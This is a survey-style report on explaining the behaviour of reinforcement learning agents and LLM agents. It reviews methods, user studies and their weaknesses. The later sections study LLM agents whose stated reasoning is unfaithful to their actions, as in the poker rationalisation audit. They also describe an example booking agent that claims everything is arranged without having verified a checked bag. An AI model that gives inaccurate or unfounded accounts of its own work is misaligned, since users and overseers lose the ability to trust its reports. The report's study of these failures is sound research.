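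Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and then lifts a beam, while robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps with the beam. The algorithm goes through each robot's tasks in order, adds a node for each new task, and draws an arrow from the previous one. When it reaches the beam again, it adds robot 2 to the existing node. Finally, it removes any arrow that the others already imply. The diagram shows that both robots lift the beam after the rubble is cleared and the fire is out. No arrow connects the rubble and the fire because the records do not show which came first.

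The diagrams are far smaller than the alternative, a set of abstract policy graphs with one for each agent. For nine agents and seven tasks, a diagram had 8 nodes and the graphs had 534. But each diagram covers a single run, while the graphs cover 100, and in this setting all 100 runs produced different diagrams. Boggess and colleagues therefore converted the diagrams into a table of which agents do which tasks and a list of ordering rules, and showed users the three most frequent plans with their probabilities.

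In the first of two studies, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. They got 4.25 out of 6 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs, a significant difference. They rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness. The questions tested whether people could get information from a summary, which is easier than predicting behaviour in a new situation.

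The second study gave 21 people explanations in the style of Hayes and Shah and asked them for predictions. The new explanations separate conditions that *must* hold from those that *may* matter. For example, an answer might be that the rubble must be cleared before the robots can lift the beam, and that the fire may also need to be out. The comparison method merged separate explanations for each robot and presented every condition as certain. The improvement in predictions, described earlier, was large for all three kinds of question, and participants rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust.

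The study used four agents and four tasks. In a larger simulated warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the explanations of when agents do a task contained 153 conditions that might matter and none that definitely did. These explanations accurately reflect the recordings, but a user could hardly predict anything from them.

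## Explaining actions by their expected consequences

A rule such as "brake if the bend is within 40 metres" lets a user predict an action but gives no reason for it. A passenger who asks why the car braked may want to hear that it would otherwise have left the road. Knowing which outcomes the policy avoids could also help the passenger guess what it will do in new cases, such as on ice. To give this kind of explanation, a program has to predict what each action would lead to. It can get the prediction from the policy's own Q-values or from a separate model of the environment.

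### Turning "why not?" into a policy

People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) turns that alternative, called the *foil*, into a policy, simulates it alongside the real one and compares the results. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, with a forest, traps and a monster in the way. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it meets a wall and then up.

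The foil policy comes from adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_t$ is what the agent learned, and $Q_I$ favours the actions the user asked about. To obtain $Q_I$, the program runs simulations in which each of those actions earns enough reward to beat the agent's usual choice. This reward is multiplied by $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the state the user asked about and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward fades, so it is almost zero at a distance of $3\sigma$. The foil policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to the agent's normal behaviour.

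The program simulates both policies for a set number of steps. Classifiers translate the simulated steps into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and the explanation lists the outcomes that occur under one policy but not the other.

When outcomes are random, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable next state at each step. An explanation built this way can leave out the reason for an action. In the earlier track car example, accelerating into the bend had a 10% chance of sending the car off the road. In the most probable future, the car stays on the road and finishes the lap sooner, so braking would seem to lose time without any benefit. Van der Waa and colleagues also mention keeping all the possible paths with their probabilities, but that is harder to put into a sentence.

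In a pilot study that measured only preference, 82 people saw pairs of prepared explanations for the grid task and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. They tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to those of a single action, and detailed explanations to sparse ones. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best next move was mostly obvious in such a simple task, so explaining one move may have seemed trivial. The preference for detail may also not hold in larger tasks, since some students in the PolicyExplainer study gave up on long text answers.

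### Splitting the Q-value by source of reward

A Q-value adds up everything the agent expects to gain and lose. *Reward decomposition* keeps the sources apart. The agent learns a separate Q-value $Q_c$ for each component $c$ of the reward, and chooses the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Researchers first used this design to speed up training, and in 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed it as a way to explain decisions. Suppose two cars are each behind a slow lorry, and the reward has one component for speed and one for safety. The numbers are invented.

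| Car | Action | Speed | Safety | Total | Total if rain doubles the safety losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Overtake | 30 | −8 | 22 | 14 |
| First | Stay behind | 18 | −1 | 17 | 16 |
| Second | Overtake | 24 | −2 | 22 | 20 |
| Second | Stay behind | 20 | −3 | 17 | 14 |

Both cars overtake, and their totals are identical. In the first car, speed favours overtaking by 12 points and safety favours staying behind by 7. In the second, both components favour overtaking. A user who sees the components and knows how rain changes the safety component can work out that rain would keep the first car behind the lorry but not the second. The decomposition for a dry road does not show the effect of rain.

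The components also depend on how the designer wrote the reward, and their names can mislead. In the bend example, braking was worth 49 points more than accelerating. Braking loses 1 point for the extra time but avoids an expected penalty of 10 points for leaving the track. The other 40 points come from the part of the lap that the car would miss after going off. A bar labelled "safety" would probably show only the 10 points, although the risk of an accident accounts for the whole advantage.

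*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Septon and colleagues, tested bar charts of these components with 127 people in a highway simulation and 159 in Pac-Man. Participants saw moments selected by either HIGHLIGHTS or random sampling. Half the groups watched video clips of these moments, and the other half saw still images, each with a bar chart beside it. All participants then judged which of two rewards each agent gave more weight to, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane.

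The bars significantly improved these judgements in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only when people saw no bars. Overall, HIGHLIGHTS images with bars were no better than randomly sampled images with bars. The combination may help when an agent's preferences are close together, but the evidence is weak because each group had only about 30 people. For one highway agent, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS images and bars, 44% with randomly sampled images and bars, and 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone.

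These results show that people can read the bars, which is easier than predicting an action. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited reward decomposition too well. In Pac-Man, they had determined each agent's preferences partly from its Q-values, so the bars showed participants some of the evidence used to decide the correct answers. They had good reason to check the Q-values, because a user who knew only the points for each item would have guessed wrong about the agent with no special weighting. That agent concentrated on ordinary pills, which are worth the least individually, because the maze contains so many of them.

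### Splitting the Q-value by time

A Q-value also conceals when the rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly down a path with four coins worth 1 point each or up a path to a treasure chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), instead produces a list with one entry per step:

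- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

The paths offer the same number of points, and the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

In general, the network predicts the next $N$ rewards separately and puts everything later into a final entry:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+1}],\; \ldots,\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1}R_{t+N-1}],\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge N}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

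The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value, so the agent can choose actions as before. To train the network, Towers and colleagues use the fact that a reward five steps away will be four steps away after the next move. The target for each entry after the first is therefore the discounted value of the entry one place earlier in the next state's list. The first entry's target is the reward the agent received.

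They retrained existing agents for three Atari games in this way, and the new agents scored about as well as the originals. In Space Invaders, the predictions showed a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which fits how often the player can shoot. These agents treat every reward as one point, so users can read an entry as the probability of a reward at that step. Predictions of rewards further ahead spread over several steps.

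Users can also compare the lists for different actions. In Seaquest, the forecast for firing now had an earlier reward than the forecast for doing nothing, but the two then converged, so waiting would only have delayed the shot. A user who saw only that firing had the higher Q-value might have thought the agent would lose its chance by waiting.

A forecast of this kind can be ambiguous. Entries of 0.5 at steps 30 and 31 could mean that one reward is certain to arrive at one of those steps, or that two rewards each have an even chance. A driver who sees a 5% chance of a collision in each of the next two seconds can't tell whether those are two separate dangers. Towers and colleagues ran no user study, so it is unknown how people would interpret the charts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits rewards by both time and component. It also forecasts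 events, which probably mean more to most users than points do.

### Chains of cause and effect

Explaining an action in points is of little use to someone who doesn't know what earns them. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain an action by the chain of events that connects it to the goal in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Their agent plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack. A person first draws a graph of which quantities, such as the number of supply depots or soldiers, influence which others. Each arrow is labelled with the action that produces the effect. A regression model then estimates the size of each effect from the agent's experience during training.

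To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the quantities that earn reward. It keeps only the first and last links, because a full chain could overwhelm the user. To answer "why not build barracks?", it also works out when barracks would have been the best choice and compares those conditions with the current state. In the example, the agent has one depot and would need three for barracks to be the best choice. The program explains that the agent builds a depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

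The study had 120 participants in four groups of 30. They watched clips and asked questions about them, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| One relevant quantity that the action would increase | 8.97 |
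| None | 8.53 |

The plain causal chain did significantly better than the last two. Half the predictions required people to combine chains they had seen separately, and they did only slightly worse on these. This is good evidence that the explanations helped with new cases, but the effect was modest, since someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

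When Madumal and colleagues later asked 30 people to explain the agent in their own words, they often mentioned a future action that the current one made possible. The group's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore adds that action to the explanation, as in "train soldiers to enable an attack". A recurrent network predicts the later action from what the agent has done so far. Ninety people tried the method in three scenarios. It did significantly better than plain causal chains in one, where participants had to choose their own next action to help the agent. They chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% with plain chains, presumably because knowing what the agent would do later helped them prepare for it.

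Saulières identifies the hand-drawn graph as the main shortcoming of this approach. If the person who draws the graph for a car leaves out motorcycles, no explanation will mention one. Saulières describes a later method that doesn't need prior knowledge of the causal structure. A graph that describes the environment reasonably well may also predict the agent's actions poorly. Madumal and colleagues' equations predicted the agent's next action correctly 95% of the time in StarCraft but only 57% of the time for a walking robot.

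### What would have changed the action

The methods so far hold the situation fixed and compare actions. One can also hold the action fixed and ask what situation would have led to it. A *counterfactual state* is a state as similar as possible to the real one in which the policy acts differently. For the car that braked at 80 km/h with a bend 30 metres ahead, the three rules from the start of this report give these answers:

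| Rule the policy follows | It would not have braked if only the distance had been | It would not have braked if only the speed had been |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if the bend is within 40 m | over 40 m | (no speed would do) |
| Brake if the bend is within 40 m and speed is above 60 km/h | over 40 m | 60 km/h or less |
| Brake if the car would reach the bend in under 2 seconds | about 44 m or more | 54 km/h or less |

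The explanation "It braked because the bend was close" fits all three rules, but the two columns together distinguish them. A single counterfactual might not be enough to do so. A user who learned only that the car would have kept its speed if the bend had been 41 metres away could not tell the first rule from the second.

When states are images, the altered state is hard to draw. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, train one network to encode a game frame without the information that determines the action, and another to redraw the frame from this encoding and a set of action probabilities. To create a counterfactual, they change the policy's internal representation as little as possible until the policy favours a different action, then redraw the frame with the new probabilities. In one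 Space Invaders frame, removing an enemy was enough to make the agent move right. Some redrawn frames showed impossible states, such as a Seaquest screen with two submarines.

Sixty people watched two agents play Space Invaders and tried to identify the faulty one, which could not see its own ship. Half of them then studied Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals, which are artificial frames in which the agent would act differently. The share of this group who identified the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%, and the share who could name the fault rose from zero to 60%. The other half saw real frames in which the agent had acted differently. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, which was not a significant change. The real frames apparently did not help because the nearest one often differed in many irrelevant ways. Artificial frames can therefore be more useful than real ones, at least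 for finding a fault that people already know exists.

### When the alternative has to be reachable

The practice of explaining a decision by the smallest change that would have altered it comes from classifiers, where it works well enough. For example, someone refused a loan can learn that a slightly higher income would have secured it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that policies need a different definition of a counterfactual explanation. Two states may look almost alike but be many actions apart, as when a wall separates two neighbouring squares. The cause of an action may also lie outside the current state. If a robotaxi takes a detour to collect a second passenger, no small change to the road would explain its route.

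A counterfactual may also serve as advice, and then the outcome lies in the future. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state $x$ to one where the policy would choose the desired action $a'$. They look for the sequence with the lowest

$$w_1 R + w_2 F + w_3 S$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are weights. $R$ is the number of actions. $F$ is low if the policy itself would be likely to take those actions. $S$ is the probability that, by the end of the sequence, random events will have left a state in which the policy does not choose $a'$. A tree search tries out sequences in the environment, so every state it finds is one that can really occur.

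A user study compared reachable counterfactuals with counterfactuals made by directly altering the features of a state, in a game where an agent shoots a dragon and trees can grow back in the agent's path. After training on examples, the 63 people who saw reachable counterfactuals predicted 76% of the agent's actions, significantly more than the 71% predicted by the 58 people who saw the other kind. When asked which of two agents would better suit a given aim, such as keeping costs low, the first group did no better than the second (53% against 59%, not a significant difference). Every participant saw explanations, so the study doesn't show how much either method helped compared with no explanation.

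Reachability can also produce answers that are true but useless. The easiest way for the track car to reach a state where it stops braking is to drive round the bend. Its passenger would learn that the car will accelerate in three seconds, but not why it braked. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, separates counterfactuals about the future from those that change the past. Counterfactuals that change the past would suit this passenger better. Gajcin's methods had trouble scaling to a bike-sharing task with many actions.

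Longer alternative sequences of actions may also be harder to learn from. *ACTER* (2024) shows users how a different sequence of earlier actions would have avoided a failure. Participants rated these explanations higher than the alternative on every measure, but the explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures.

### A world model run backwards

Users who can't retrain an agent may still be able to change its environment, for example by moving the furniture around a robot. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) aim to show these users what the environment should have been like for the agent to act as they wished. Their agent has a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They add a reverse world model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, which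 predicts the earlier state from the later one. The user names the action the agent should have taken, the forward model predicts the state it would have led to, and the reverse model predicts the state that would have come before.

Four agents were trained to make coffee in a small game world, each in one fixed layout. An object was then removed, moved or blocked so that the agent had difficulty with the task. Seventy people watched videos of the agents in the changed layouts and saw four snapshots from each video. With every snapshot, 37 of the participants also saw a picture of what the agent "expected". All participants had to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions.

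| What had changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People with the pictures were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and found the task less demanding, and they took no longer to do it. The improvement is large, but participants could have found the answer by spotting the difference between two pictures. Each agent had learned only one layout, so the "expected" picture would mostly have shown that layout. Participants did worst when the missing object had nothing to do with the recipe. That case reveals the most about the policy because it shows the agent relying on something it doesn't need. The study did not test whether people could predict the agent's actions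 or control it by changing its surroundings.

If both models were perfect and each state had only one possible predecessor, going one step forward and one step back would return to the actual state. The procedure produces a different state because the reverse model was trained only on familiar layouts and predicts what usually came before. Singh and colleagues say that its predictions stay within what the agent trained on, and they regard this as a way to reveal the agent's expectations. But the procedure doesn't ensure that the policy would take the desired action in the generated state. Running the policy on that state would be an easy way to check.

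### Wrong predictions and mistaken purposes

A wrong prediction can still correctly explain an action if the policy acted on it. An agent with decomposed Q-values adds up the components for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. If a car controlled by such an agent brakes because it wrongly predicts a collision, "it expected a collision" is the correct explanation and exposes the fault. The transition model of van der Waa and colleagues and the causal equations of Madumal and colleagues are separate from the policy, so their errors can give the user a reason that played no part in the decision. A policy that only copies human drivers may make no predictions, in which case any expectation in the explanation comes from whoever built the explanation.

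Answers to "why not?" are especially prone to this problem because they depend on actions the agent rarely takes, so there is little experience of them to learn from. Singh and colleagues add that world models tend to lose information about environment dynamics that don't matter to the policy, and suggest making the agent explore more widely during training.

Even a correctly predicted consequence may not be the reason for an action. Suppose a highway agent earns reward for keeping to the right, and a simulation shows that it also uses less fuel there. "It keeps right to save fuel" describes a real consequence but would wrongly lead a user to expect the car to change lanes whenever another lane used less fuel. Reward decomposition avoids this mistake because it includes only outcomes that earned reward in training.

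A forecast of reward does not show what the policy learned to do to get the reward. In the coffee experiment, an agent that always found a cow in the same corner may have learned to go to the cow or to go to the corner. Either behavior would have produced milk at the same moment in every training run, so the forecasts of reward could be identical. To find out which the agent learned, one has to move the cow and see where the agent goes.

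## Written accounts generated from records of behaviour

A language model can read records of far more behaviour than anyone has time to watch and describe the patterns in a page of text. This saves the user work, but the summary, unlike a clip, may describe something that never happened.

### From fifty episodes to one page

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of SySLLM, which writes a summary of an RL agent's policy from recordings. It first runs the agent and uses hand-written rules to turn every step into two captions, one for what the agent observes and one for what it does. For the track car, an entry might read "speed 80 km/h, bend 30 metres ahead, action: brake". The summary can only draw on what the captions contain.

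Most of the tests used MiniGrid, a set of small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid and sees only part of it. Admoni and colleagues logged 50 episodes per agent and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo with a description of the task. They prompted it to identify recurring patterns, responses to obstacles and differences between episodes, and to estimate how far the agent can see. When a log is too long for the model, SySLLM splits it, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries, and either round of summarising can omit a rare event.

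The model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so SySLLM has it write ten summaries and picks one. A second model converts each summary $T_i$ into a list of numbers $\phi(T_i)$ that represents its meaning. SySLLM averages the ten lists and measures how far each summary lies from the average:

$$c = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\phi(T_i), \qquad d_i = \lVert \phi(T_i) - c\rVert$$

It then ranks the ten summaries by distance from the average and takes the fifth. Admoni and colleagues expect summaries near the average to describe broad regularities and those further away to contain more specific details, so the middle one is a compromise. The comparison doesn't use the log, so if most of the summaries contain the same mistake, the chosen one probably will too.

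The 2025 version of *From Actions to Words* includes a full sample summary for an agent that has to find a key and open a door. According to the summary, the agent turns towards the nearest key or door once it has identified one, and usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps, which fits the measured average of about 20. But the summary also refers to 70 episodes when the log contained 50, possibly because the prompt mentions a limit of 70 steps per episode. In the researchers' tests the agent failed to open the door about 7% of the time, so we would expect three or four failures in 50 episodes. The summary describes none, so users can't learn from it when the agent fails.

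Admoni and colleagues list some of the generated claims next to performance figures that are supposed to support them. For an agent that has to get past a strip of lava, the claim that it "jumps gap consistently" appears next to a success rate of 100%. MiniGrid agents cannot jump. The success rate shows that the agent got past the lava, but it doesn't support any particular description of how.

Ordinary software could count episodes and failures exactly, leaving the language model less to get wrong. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) goes further by using the language model to interpret the user's question and drawing the answer from a list of state conditions linked to each action. The researchers score these conditions as one would score a rule, by how well they represent the recorded data.

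### Agreement with experts

To check SySLLM's accuracy, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who work on RL as experts. Each student watched two-minute videos of several agents and summarised their behaviour, following much the same instructions as the model. The researchers then split all the summaries into separate claims. *Recall* is the share of an expert's claims that the generated summary covers, and *precision* is the share of the generated claims that experts accepted. A partial match counts as half.

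For six MiniGrid agents, recall averaged 0.81 and precision 0.82. Both averages rise to 0.84 in the 2026 version, but only because it adds two agents that play Crafter, a game of survival and tool-making. The MiniGrid scores have not changed. The experts also differed from one another. For the agent with the key and door, the same generated summary covered 50% of one expert's claims and 92% of another's.

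These scores are good for a model with no special training for the task, but they still mean that roughly one claim in six earned no credit, or one in three earned only half. Readers cannot tell from the text which claims these are. For example, all the experts rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", but it looks as plausible as the rest.

The experts had seen only two minutes of behaviour per agent, so they could judge whether a claim fitted the video but not whether it would hold in states the video did not show. A fault that appeared in neither the video nor the log would not lower either score.

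### Preferred to clips, but no better for recognising an agent

Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM's text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, which show varied high-stakes moments. The 192 people in the analysis each watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated a text summary and a clip summary of the same agent. The text got higher ratings on all eight scales, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% preferred it.

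Next, participants received either text or clips about an agent and had to pick that agent from three 20-second videos. They did this for the agent that headed for its goal, one that could see only a 3-by-3 area, and one that moved at random. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.39 and 0.41). For the agent with the limited view, however, participants who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the clips.

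Some participants preferred the text because it explained *why* the agent acted as it did. One had learned from it that the agent used a "maze strategy" of always turning right at a wall. This should worry anyone who relies on such summaries, because the reasons are GPT-4 Turbo's guesses, based only on captions of what the agent observed and did. Turning right at walls may describe the 50 recorded episodes well, but the agent may not follow that rule on a different grid. Neither task in the study could have tested this, because participants didn't have to predict what an agent would do next.

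### Explaining a failure or remembering the game

Language models are trained on a lot of text about the standard test environments, so a model that explains why a simulated spacecraft crashed may be analysing the recording or repeating the usual reasons for crashes in that game. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* by hiding which game the recording came from.

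The researchers collected 44 failures from Lunar Lander and 47 from Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 then explained each failure from the last 50 steps in Lunar Lander or the last two states in Frozen Lake. The researchers disguised one version of Lunar Lander by removing the game's name from the prompt and reversing the way the prompt presented the state. GPT-5 scored all the explanations on six qualities, judging correctness by comparing them with explanations written by people.

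When the game was disguised, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while their scores for helpfulness and conciseness stayed the same or rose. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues see this as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied on memory and that DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the recording. GPT-5 also scored its own explanations, which may have raised its scores, although one of the researchers read all the explanations and found the scores mostly reasonable.

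A drop in correctness when the name is hidden is only weak evidence of recitation. Hiding the name removes a cue for memory, but it also removes the information that the numbers describe a spacecraft, which helps a model interpret them correctly. A more revealing test would keep the name and change the game, for instance by swapping the left and right engines. A model that relied on memory would then name the wrong engine, even though the recording shows the craft turning the other way.

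Adding the game's full documentation to the prompt lowered the average score on all six qualities, mostly because the answers became long and strayed from the instructions. Only Llama 3.2's explanations became more correct.

A correct explanation of one failure does not necessarily reveal a fault in the policy. In Frozen Lake, the agent sometimes slips sideways, so a fall into a hole may result from a bad move or from a good move and bad luck. Telling which requires seeing what the agent does in the same position on other occasions.

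### When the agent gives its own reasons

Agents that are themselves language models usually write some reasoning before they act, but this text can be consistent with more than one policy. Suppose a booking agent writes "I chose this flight because it is the cheapest" and books the first flight on a page sorted by price. The agent may compare prices, or it may always take the first result. Reading its reasoning more closely would not show which, but sorting the page by departure time would.

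The written reasoning can influence the action, since the text becomes part of the model's input, but it can also be plausible and have no effect on what follows. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that tool results, retrieved documents and changes to the agent's memory may influence a decision more than anything in the stated reasoning, and recommend checking each stated intention against the action and tool output that came after it.

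*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers check language models' claims against facts by having the models play Texas Hold'em poker. Before every move, the model must commit to an action, briefly describe its reasoning and fill in a short form with its claims about the situation. The game engine calculates the relevant facts independently. For example, if the pot holds 80 chips and the model must add 20 to stay in, the final pot is 100, so the model needs at least a 20% chance of winning. If it claims good odds when its chance is 10%, the claim contradicts the facts.

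A rule-based program and a second language model audited each explanation. An explanation counted as "faithful" if its claims, the action and the facts agreed, and as "rationalised" if they clashed or the player left out something important. Most explanations were faithful before the first shared cards appeared. The proportion of rationalised explanations then rose sharply and stayed at about that level for the rest of the hand. Wang and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning becomes less faithful as decisions become more complex.

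The audit checks whether an explanation fits the facts, which is slightly different from whether the stated reason drove the action, as its labels suggest. If a player miscalculates its odds and stays in because of the miscalculation, its explanation would count as rationalised even though the stated reason did drive the action. A player could also act out of habit and give a reason that happens to fit. More complex positions also offer more facts to get wrong or leave out. The audit found the most fault after the shared cards appeared, but it was also least reliable there, because the auditing model's scores agreed less well with the rule-based program.

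Another experiment by Wang and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it changes the model's prompt directly. Each player keeps a profile of every opponent, with numbers for traits such as aggressiveness. Wang and colleagues altered one number, kept the rest of the prompt the same, and had the model decide again, with 50 repetitions for each model and direction of change. Altering an opponent's aggressiveness changed the action in 26% of cases, and 89% of the shifts went in the expected direction. The figures for risk tolerance were almost the same. So the profiles affect play at least some of the time. One could test stated reasons the same way, by editing the reasoning before the agent acts and checking whether the action changes.

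The study also used six language models as auditors to judge whether a player had overestimated or underestimated a trait of its opponent. They were right between 95% and nearly 100% of the time. When they gave numerical scores instead, the correlation with the opponents' actual behaviour ranged from 0.12 to 0.72, depending on the model. It is therefore safer to ask a language model for simple categories than for marks out of ten.

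### Reports that follow the log of a run

If an agent's own account is unreliable, one can explain its behaviour from its *execution trace*, the log of its actions, tool calls and tool results. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) turns this log into a structured report and then into a short text for users. A language model first splits the user's goal into requirements that can be checked separately.

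For every requirement at every step, the report then records whether the agent, judging by its next action, treats the requirement as settled, and whether the log contains evidence that it is. This evidence may come from outside, such as a search result, or from the agent's own notes and the inputs it gives to tools. A language model proposes these entries, and each must point to a specific place in the log. Ordinary software discards entries whose pointers are missing or of the wrong kind, and computes the labels.

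Suppose a user asks an agent to book a non-stop flight to Oslo on 12 May with a checked bag. The agent searches for flights on 12 May and finds a non-stop one, but the results do not mention bags. It opens the flight's details to check for stops. The details confirm that there are none but do not mention bags either. The agent books the flight and tells the user that everything is arranged.

| When | Requirement | Next action treats it as settled | Agent's own notes or inputs support it | Tool results support it | Label |
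|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 12 May | yes | yes | yes | fully grounded |
| After the search | Non-stop | no | no | yes | missed external evidence |
| After the search | Checked bag | no | no | no | genuine gap |
| After the details | Non-stop | yes | no | yes | externally grounded |
| After the details | Checked bag | yes | no | no | ungrounded |

The second row records a harmless inefficiency in which the agent looked up something it had already found. The user needs the last row, which records a problem that the agent's closing message did not indicate. A language model turns the report into text, using only what the report contains, and might write, "The agent booked the flight without finding out whether it included a checked bag."

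The label does not show whether the agent assumed that the fare included a bag or lost track of the request. A user would want to know, because these two errors may lead to different behaviour on the next booking.

A weakness of the labels is that an unfounded assumption counts as a mismatch between behaviour and evidence only if the agent doesn't write it down. If the agent in the example had written "this airline includes a checked bag" in its notes before booking, with nothing to back it up, the note would count as evidence from the agent itself. The label would then change from "ungrounded" to "self grounded", which Vineis and colleagues classify as agreement between behaviour and evidence. Users should therefore treat "self grounded" as a warning whenever the matter depends on facts outside the agent.

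The method also accepts tool results without checking them. If the airline's page is out of date, the report will count the wrong information as evidence. Vineis and colleagues state clearly that the method explains the process and does not check whether the answer is right.

### How people and an automated judge rated the reports

Vineis and colleagues applied their method to 548 logs of agents that answered difficult questions with tools such as web search. For 32 of the logs, a person read through the log and wrote a reference report. The method's reports reproduced 82% of the reference entries on average. The same language model reproduced 6% when it filled in the whole report from a single prompt.

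The gap is large, but the scoring was very strict. An entry counted as wrong if any part of it was wrong, including the pointer to the evidence, so a correct account of the run that cited the wrong line would have scored nothing. The generated reports were also weaker for one of the three agents (64%), whose logs contain mostly internal reasoning and no explicit calls to external tools.

People then gave a positive overall rating to 97% of the texts based on the generated reports, compared with 31% of those that a language model wrote directly from the log. Many of the direct texts read well, and 73% got a positive rating for covering the essential information. But when the raters compared these texts with the log, they judged 46% unfaithful.

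An automated judge, also a language model, rated texts for the whole collection and likewise preferred the ones based on reports. However, it rated the direct texts far too highly. Of the 23 direct texts that both people and the judge rated for overall quality, people approved 22% and the judge approved 83%. Across all the methods, the judge gave a poor overall rating to only 11 of the 33 texts that people had rated poorly. Fluent writing seems to have raised the judge's ratings more than it raised people's.

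The judge became much more critical when it could compare each text with the structured report. It rejected 14 of the 16 texts that people considered unfaithful to the log, but also about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted. These 20 or so texts made up more than half of its rejections. The judge could still be useful for deciding which explanations a person should check.

The human ratings cover only 12 different questions, and the raters assessed the texts' quality. Nobody tested whether ordinary users could use a report to find an agent's mistake or predict what the agent would do on another question.

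### Counting faults over many runs

Chaduvula and colleagues looked for faults across many runs, because a report on one booking cannot show whether the agent often forgets bags. They used a *rubric*, a list of things an agent should do, such as choosing suitable tools and recovering from errors. GPT-5 read the log of each run, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and flagged every item the agent had violated. The researchers then compared how often each flag appeared in failed and successful runs.

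One set of runs came from 50 airline customer-service tasks, in which an agent searches for, changes and cancels bookings.

| Fault flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the current situation | 53% | 19% |
| Acting against the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Departing from the plan | 21% | 13% |
| Not recovering from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
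| Using a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

Errors in tracking the situation, such as working from an outdated version of a booking, were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs flagged for such errors succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for other runs. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because the agent could recover from such mistakes or because agents that attempt more also make more small errors.

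The 2.7 figure is based on few cases, since the percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. Elsewhere the paper gives 22 failures and 28 successes for the same tasks, and does not explain the discrepancy. A chi-squared test on the first set of counts gives p = 0.014, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six kinds of fault. The figures also don't show that tracking errors caused the failures, although the paper's abstract describes them as reducing the chance of success by 49%. A complicated request could easily produce both a tracking error and a failed booking.

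The second set of runs provides little evidence because the agent succeeded on only two of the 33 web-browsing tasks. The judge flagged a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither of the successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this fault as decisive, but if the flags were unrelated to success, there would still be a 29% chance that neither successful run was flagged.

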